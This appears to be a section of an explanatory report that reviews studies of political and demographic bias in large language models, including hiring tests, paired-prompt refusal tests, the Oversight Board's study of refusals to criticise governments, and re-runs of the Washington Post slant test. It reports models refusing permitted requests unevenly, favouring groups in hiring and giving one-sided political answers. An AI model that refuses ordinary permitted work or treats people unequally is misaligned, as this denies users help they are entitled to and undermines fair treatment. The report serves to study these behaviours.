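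Even hiring tests differ in the direction of the bias they find. *FAIRE* (2025), a test of résumé screening, reports that GPT-4o clearly preferred Asian applicants' résumés, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B were biased against Asian and black applicants. The wording of the job advertisement may also matter. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* cites a study in which advertisements in male-dominated fields stressed leadership and technical skill, and ChatGPT showed the same slant when it assessed candidates.

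Researchers also disagree about the remedy. Rozado recommends hiding names and other demographic details from the model. When Gaebler and colleagues did this with the real applications, the differences in how often each group received high ratings hardly changed, and models could still infer applicants' race and gender from what remained. The rating differences might reflect real differences in qualifications, so they do not prove discrimination. But removing a name does not guarantee that a model will ignore the applicant's group.

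### From single jokes to systematic tests of refusals

Many complaints about woke AI concern refusals. A typical one consists of two screenshots, in which a chatbot tells a joke about one religion and declines to tell one about another. This is a paired prompt, but a single pair is weak evidence because a model's replies vary from one attempt to the next. If a model refused half of all requests for religious jokes at random, one request about each religion would produce a joke and a refusal half the time, even though the model treated the two religions identically. Someone who tries several pairs will soon get a result like this and can post only the most striking one.

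A better test repeats each request many times, words it in several ways and compares the refusal rates. The researcher also has to decide what counts as a refusal, since a model can respond to a request for a joke with something too bland to be funny. Some refusals are justified. OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* counts "political refusals" as one of five kinds of bias, but only when the company's own rules for its models give no valid reason to decline.

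Anthropic, the developer of Claude, ran a much larger test of this kind, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). The test used 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one request about Democratic healthcare policy and a matching one about Republican policy. They included requests for essays, arguments, analysis and funny stories. Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the replies on whether both sides received equally good help, whether a reply acknowledged opposing views, and whether the model refused.

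On the first measure, which Anthropic calls even-handedness, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 66%. Grok 4 refused almost no requests, the two Claude models refused 3% and 5%, and Llama 4 refused the most, at 9%. These averages do not show which side's requests were refused more often, but they limit how large the gap could be. If half the requests came from each side, a 3% average would mean a refusal rate of at most 6% on one side, with none on the other.

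Anthropic tested its own models, with one of its own models as the main grader, and had a commercial reason to want a good result. Fortune (2025) reported that Anthropic released the scores as the Trump administration was intensifying its campaign against "woke AI". Anthropic also trains Claude to be even-handed, so the test measures something close to what the company was training for. The models also ran under different conditions, because Claude, Grok and Llama had their usual system prompts (the standing instructions a developer places before a conversation) and GPT-5 and Gemini did not.

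It counts in the test's favour that Anthropic published the prompts and grading instructions so that others could repeat it, and that two competitors' models scored slightly higher than Claude. GPT-5, used as a second grader, agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness 92% of the time, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed with each other 85% of the time. Agreement between models shows that they apply the instructions consistently, but they could still share a bias.

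The two graders differed most over Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply was neutral in tone but did not do what the user had asked, while Claude marked such pairs down. Llama's low score therefore depends partly on whether such pairs count as unequal treatment.

Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) gives scores of 95% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 96% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, and names three outside organisations that were reviewing how its models handle political speech. High scores like these are compatible with Rozado's finding that models lean left when they write policy recommendations, because a model can help a Democrat and a Republican write essays equally well and still propose left-leaning policies when nobody specifies a side.

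### Refusals to criticise governments

Unequal refusals can also have causes unrelated to left and right. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether ten models would criticise governments and their leaders. The Board is an independent body that reviews Meta's content decisions, and one of the models was Meta's. The study covered five places that enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, Britain and the United States). In March 2026 the Board's researchers asked each model for protest flyers and satirical limericks about leaders and institutions in all ten places.

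The models refused 34% of these requests for the restrictive group and 14% for the permissive one. The researchers counted a limerick without criticism as a refusal. They wrote every prompt in English and sent it from Australia, so the models were not simply obeying the user's local law.

AP's *AI chatbots at risk of fueling government restrictions on online speech* (2026) reports that Claude would write a pamphlet against Donald Trump or King Charles III, but not against China's leader, Saudi Arabia's crown prince or the king of Thailand. A researcher who had compared only Trump with Xi Jinping might have called this left-wing bias, because Claude would attack a Republican but not a Communist. Its refusals to criticise the Thai king and the Saudi crown prince make that explanation unlikely. Calvert's *Chilling Political Dissent* (2026) likewise treats the Board's finding as a different problem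 from the ideological distortion that worries American regulators.

When the models gave an opinion, they were more likely to tell users to support the permissive governments than the restrictive ones. They were also more likely to advise against protesting in the restrictive countries, often because of the danger to the user. Caution about safety could also explain some of the refused flyers, but the Oversight Board could not determine the cause. It lists the training text, later training and deliberate restrictions as possible causes.

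The models' own explanations do not establish why they refused some requests. Gemini 3 Pro declined to write a flyer about Thailand's king, citing the country's law against insulting the monarchy. Other refusals cited a general policy against criticising named world leaders, but the models that gave this reason also wrote the flyers about Trump and King Charles.

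## Whether the findings hold across models, versions and research teams

Developers replace their models every few months, so a result from 2023 or 2024 may describe a system that few people still use. Researchers can check whether the result holds by repeating the test on newer versions and on other companies' models, and other teams can look for the same result with a different method. The finding that models lean left on political questions holds up better under these checks than the findings that they treat groups unequally.

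### Newer versions on the same test

Rozado repeated his questionnaires as new models came out. In January 2025 he compared OpenAI's o1 models, which work through a problem before answering, with GPT-4o and GPT-3.5. He also found that the models of the Chinese company DeepSeek had similar political preferences to American ones. The politics of Silicon Valley staff therefore cannot fully explain the left lean, though DeepSeek's models could have picked it up from American text. In his April 2025 update the newest models still leaned left. Grok-3 was nearer the centre, most clearly when he averaged its scores on four tests.

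Results from hiring tests have been less stable. In *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026) tested 14 models released from May 2023 onwards. They took about 6,000 real American advertisements for entry-level jobs and invented four pairs of applicants for each. The two applicants in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a typically black name and the other a typically white one. The model saw one applicant at a time and answered "yes" or "no" on whether to offer a telephone interview.

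Only the pairs in which one applicant got a "yes" and the other a "no" reveal a preference. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted just the white applicant in 953 pairs and just the black applicant in 443. The gap was therefore (953 − 443) ÷ 24,024, or 2.1 percentage points in favour of white applicants. To check whether chance could explain such a gap, Gao and colleagues used McNemar's test:

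χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² ÷ (b + c)

Here b and c are the two counts. If a model had no preference, the result would exceed 3.84 less than one time in twenty. GPT-3.5-turbo's counts give about 186. GPT-5.4-mini, released in March 2026, had counts of 871 and 904. These give 0.6, so the model showed no detectable preference.

None of the 13 later models significantly favoured white applicants. After correction for the number of tests, seven significantly favoured black applicants, by margins ranging from 0.6 points for GPT-4o-mini to 3.0 points for Llama 3.1 8B, both released in July 2024. Gender followed a similar pattern. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.9 points, while ten of the 12 later models tested favoured women, by up to 5.8 points for Claude 3 Haiku (March 2024).

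Gao and colleagues call this a reversal across generations of models, but their evidence for the earlier generation comes only from GPT-3.5-turbo, which accepted 91% of the applicants and so hardly screened them. In the study of teaching applications described earlier, Gaebler and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 rated black, Hispanic and Asian applicants above white ones. The same family of models can therefore favour different groups depending on the task.

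Gao and colleagues suggest that developers first overcorrected when fine-tuning their models and have since moved towards neutrality. OpenAI's models fit that sequence. However, the newest model in the study, GLM-5.1 (April 2026) from the Chinese company Zhipu, still favoured black applicants by 1.6 points. The study did not include base models, so it cannot show what fine-tuning changed.

Kaufmann's account of equal outcomes would predict the preference for black and female applicants. His theory also implies a stronger preference by race than by sex, but the racial gaps were mostly around a point or less, and Claude 3 Haiku had the largest preference for women and no significant preference by race.

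Refusal rates have changed more sharply. In *Divine LLaMAs*, Plaza-del-Arco, Cercas Curry and colleagues (2024) told models to take on a persona, such as a practising Muslim or a "cultural Catholic", and name the main emotion they would feel during each of 7,586 everyday events from an international survey on emotions. Llama 2 13B refused 56% of prompts with a Jewish persona and 32% of those with a Muslim one, compared with 6% to 9% for Catholics, Hindus and Protestants. Llama 3 70B refused almost none, including 0.04% of those with a Jewish persona.

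That comparison mixes two changes, because the second model was both newer and much larger. Llama 2 70B, from the older generation, already refused very little. The closest match in size to Llama 2 13B is Llama 3 8B, which refused 7.7% of the prompts with a Jewish persona, so the newer generation probably did refuse less. But Llama 3 8B's most common "emotion" for Jewish personas was "kvetch", a word of Yiddish origin for complaining, so fewer refusals did not mean better treatment, and a test that counted only refusals would have missed this.

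### What Democrats and Republicans see

Most of the studies of political opinion described so far depend on a questionnaire or on a model that grades other models. For *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models* (2025), the political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall instead asked 10,007 Americans to judge the answers that 24 models from eight companies gave to 30 political questions. According to the Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), the respondents compared answers in pairs without knowing which model had written them. They made 180,126 judgements, about 18 each.

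*Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that respondents saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. Republicans perceived a slant in the models of all eight companies, and Democrats in those of seven. The perceived slant of OpenAI's models was four times that of Google's, which respondents could not reliably tell from neutral. Respondents also rated DeepSeek's models as neutral, although Rozado had found them as left-leaning as American ones. Models from xAI, Elon Musk's company, which develops Grok, had the second-largest perceived slant.

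Democrats saw less slant than Republicans did but mostly agreed on its direction. This agreement is important evidence because a slant seen only by Republicans could have been explained by their own position. The method still measures perception, and an accurate answer can seem slanted to someone who dislikes the facts. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall tried to limit this problem by choosing questions that depend on values, such as whether to keep the death penalty.

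They also found that a simple instruction to be neutral made the answers seem less slanted, and Republicans then became modestly more interested in using the models. Since one sentence can reduce the lean, it is a default way of answering, and users may not see it if a company or an application adds its own instructions.

In a second round, covering models released by late summer 2025, Americans judged Grok the most left-leaning of the major models, and Gemini was the only one without a noticeable slant. Hall describes these results in *AI's Political Architecture*, which also reports that models' ratings of political slant often differ from those of ordinary Americans. This is a problem for Rozado's use of GPT-4o-mini as a grader, and for the companies' own tests.

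For one of those tests, its October 2025 evaluation, OpenAI wrote about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic had five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking graded the answers from 0 (objective) to 1 (very biased). The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the two GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower. Charged liberal prompts reduced objectivity more than charged conservative ones did.

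OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's responses in real use show signs of political bias. That figure counts all responses, including those about subjects such as cooking. If one response in a thousand concerned politics, bias could still appear in almost a tenth of the political ones. The 30% improvement is more informative because it compares versions on the same prompts, but OpenAI tested its own products using its own model and definition of bias. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* (2025) also objects that the company gave outsiders no way to reproduce the test.

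### Quizzes by other teams

The Brookings researchers repeated Rozado's approach on seven chatbots in 2025. They gave each one the Political Compass and the Pew Research Center's 16-question Political Typology Quiz, using the wording of Rozado's 2024 prompts. They asked every question three times and used the most frequent answer. When a chatbot did not choose an answer, they pressed it for one up to five times.

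The mainstream chatbots that answered were still left-leaning, so Brookings found no sign that Donald Trump's return to office had moved them right. Grok was the exception on the Political Compass, where it had shifted right since Rozado's test, but Pew's quiz classed it as an "establishment liberal". Arya, which the right-wing social network Gab built to be conservative, scored furthest right on both quizzes. Truth Search, from Trump's Truth Social, relied on the search company Perplexity and scored as liberal on both, even though it cited mostly conservative outlets.

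Two models largely stopped giving usable answers. Gemini refused every question, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, released on 29 September 2025, refused far more often than Claude Sonnet 4 had. When the newer Claude did choose, it sometimes added that the choice was arbitrary. A questionnaire cannot measure how a model's political lean changes between versions if the newer version does not answer. In *Are LLMs (Really) Ideological?*, Wachter, Radloff and colleagues (2025) treat avoidance itself as a result. They used item response theory, a statistical method from psychological testing, and found that models often avoided ideological prompts, which led them to question earlier claims of partisan bias.

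A Danish team tested for political bias outside American politics. In February and March 2026, Stephanie Brandl and colleagues tested models from the ChatGPT, Gemini, Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families on statements from Danish "candidate tests", which voters use to compare their views with politicians'. All the models were at the centre or left of it, near the Social Democrats and the green party The Alternative, according to the University of Copenhagen's *Researchers: Chatbots are biased and should not be used for political advice*. Brandl adds that colleagues in Germany, Norway and the Netherlands have found the same.

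In a second experiment, the team built fictitious voters from real candidates' answers and asked the models which party each voter should choose. The models disproportionately recommended three parties: the far-left Red–Green Alliance, the centrist Moderates and the economically right-wing Liberal Alliance. Some models never gave the Conservatives, Venstre or the Denmark Democrats as a first choice. A simple preference for the left would not produce this pattern. The models may have been trained on too little text about Danish parties, since most of their training text is in English.

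### The *Washington Post* test and its re-run

In June 2026, Kevin Schaul of *The Washington Post* tested more recent models for *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?* (Schaul, 2026). Schaul asked each model the 30 questions from Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, and told it to answer in no more than 30 words and at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning ones or both.

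GPT-5.5, the model behind ChatGPT, gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of its answers and only right-leaning arguments in one. The left-only share was 70% for DeepSeek V4 Pro, 50% for Arya, 43% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 40% for Grok 4.3, according to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave both sides in 93% of its answers and was the only model to offer an argument for the military conquest of new territory.

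The companies disputed the findings. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company could not replicate them and had built ChatGPT "to be objective by default". Google said it could not reproduce Gemini's one-sided answers. Anthropic said the test did not reflect how most people use its products, and that Claude normally has more room for context.

*Does ChatGPT really have a strong left-wing bias?*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, supports Anthropic's objection. It repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, then removed the test's unusual conditions one after another. The last step dropped questions on which one party's voters mostly reject the position assigned to their side, keeping only those where at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one.

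| Conditions | GPT-5.5, left-leaning arguments only | Claude Opus 4.8, left-leaning arguments only |
|---|---|---|
| Published *Post* result | 80% | 43% |
| Re-run with the same instructions | similar | 38% |
| No 30-word limit | 62% | 17% |
| No instructions at all | 34% | 9% |
| No instructions, fringe questions removed | 16% | 0% |

The re-run with the same instructions supports the accuracy of Schaul's figures, but the other rows show how much those figures depend on the setup. Those rows also suggest why OpenAI could not replicate the result, if its staff asked the questions in the ordinary way. One instruction told the models not to give "the essay" a title. The re-run's author suspects that the word "essay" prompted them to argue for one side, though the differences were within the margin of error. Westwood, Grimmer and Hall had used the same instructions with a longer word limit,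 so if the suspicion is right, their models may also have seemed more one-sided than they are in ordinary use.

Because a model can mention both sides and still favour one, the re-run used two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, to rescore the answers given without instructions, excluding those to fringe questions. They rated 73% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29% of Claude's as favouring the left at least somewhat. Only 11% of GPT-5.5's answers, and none of Claude's, took a solidly left-wing position overall. The graders came from the same two companies as the models they graded, though GPT-5.6 Sol matched the *Post*'s own labels in 178 of 180 cases. As with Rozado's questionnaires, changing the method affected the size of the lean much more than its direction.

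The re-run's author thinks models are becoming more even-handed as they improve, and that GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 are much better at this than the models of 2024. But a reader commented on the analysis that GPT-5.6 currently scores furthest left of all models on both scales of the Political Compass, and that GPT-4o is among the most moderate. Both could be right, because a newer model may present both sides when it can and still pick the left-leaning option when a questionnaire allows only one answer.

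### Why the results for Grok disagree

Gemini's results are fairly consistent. Americans judged Google's models the least slanted, Gemini refused the Brookings quizzes, and it presented both sides in the *Post* test. The main exception is Rozado, who ranked Gemini 1.5 Flash the most slanted of 20 models, though that was a much older version.

Grok's results vary far more. It scored near the centre on Rozado's questionnaires in April 2025, but Americans judged it the most left-leaning model later that year. In the Brookings tests, it had moved to the right on the Political Compass but still scored on the left in Pew's quiz. Its results vary partly because xAI changes it deliberately. Brookings reports that in July 2025 Grok named misinformation as the biggest threat to Western civilisation. Musk called the answer idiotic and promised a fix, and the next day's version named low fertility rates.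 *The New York Times* compared the May and July versions and found that the answers to more than half its questions had moved to the right.

In late March 2026, the *Financial Times* published a test by its journalist John Burn-Murdoch, who had language models pose as users and discuss political subjects with the main chatbots. He gave half of these simulated users opinions taken from survey data, which MediaCat's *Will AI calm us all down a bit?* identifies as the Cooperative Election Study, a large survey of Americans. He classed ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek as centre-left and Grok as centre-right, and concluded that all of them nudge people away from extreme positions.

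Burn-Murdoch did not measure whether any person changed their mind. According to a critical article by James Rosen-Birch in UnHerd (2026), he calculated each user's new position as a weighted average:

new position = 0.8 × user's starting position + 0.2 × chatbot's position

On a scale from −10 (far left) to +10 (far right), with a chatbot at +2, a user who starts at −8 ends at −6, and one who starts at +8 ends at +6.8. Both move towards the centre, while a user at zero moves slightly to the right, to +0.4. The formula moves people away from the extremes whenever the chatbot's position is moderate, so the finding is where the chatbots stood rather than how far they moved anyone.

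Rosen-Birch objects that researchers in the study cited for the 20% weight told the models to persuade people, which ordinary chatbots are not trying to do. He adds that models tend to agree with their users. If a chatbot answered the user at −8 from a position of −7, the 20% weight would move the user only to −7.8.

The *Post* and the *Financial Times* could both be right about Grok, because they measured different things. The *Post* counted one-sided answers, while Burn-Murdoch estimated an overall position. If a model gives six answers at −1 and four at +3, most of its answers lean left, but its average is +0.6, right of centre. Grok 4.3 may have such a mixture. It gave more right-leaning answers than any other model in the *Post* test, and The Decoder notes that its answer on transgender rights was exclusively right-leaning and matched Musk's public position. The tests also differed in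 their questions and the length of the exchange. The *Financial Times* published about three months before the *Post*, so it may have used an earlier version of Grok.
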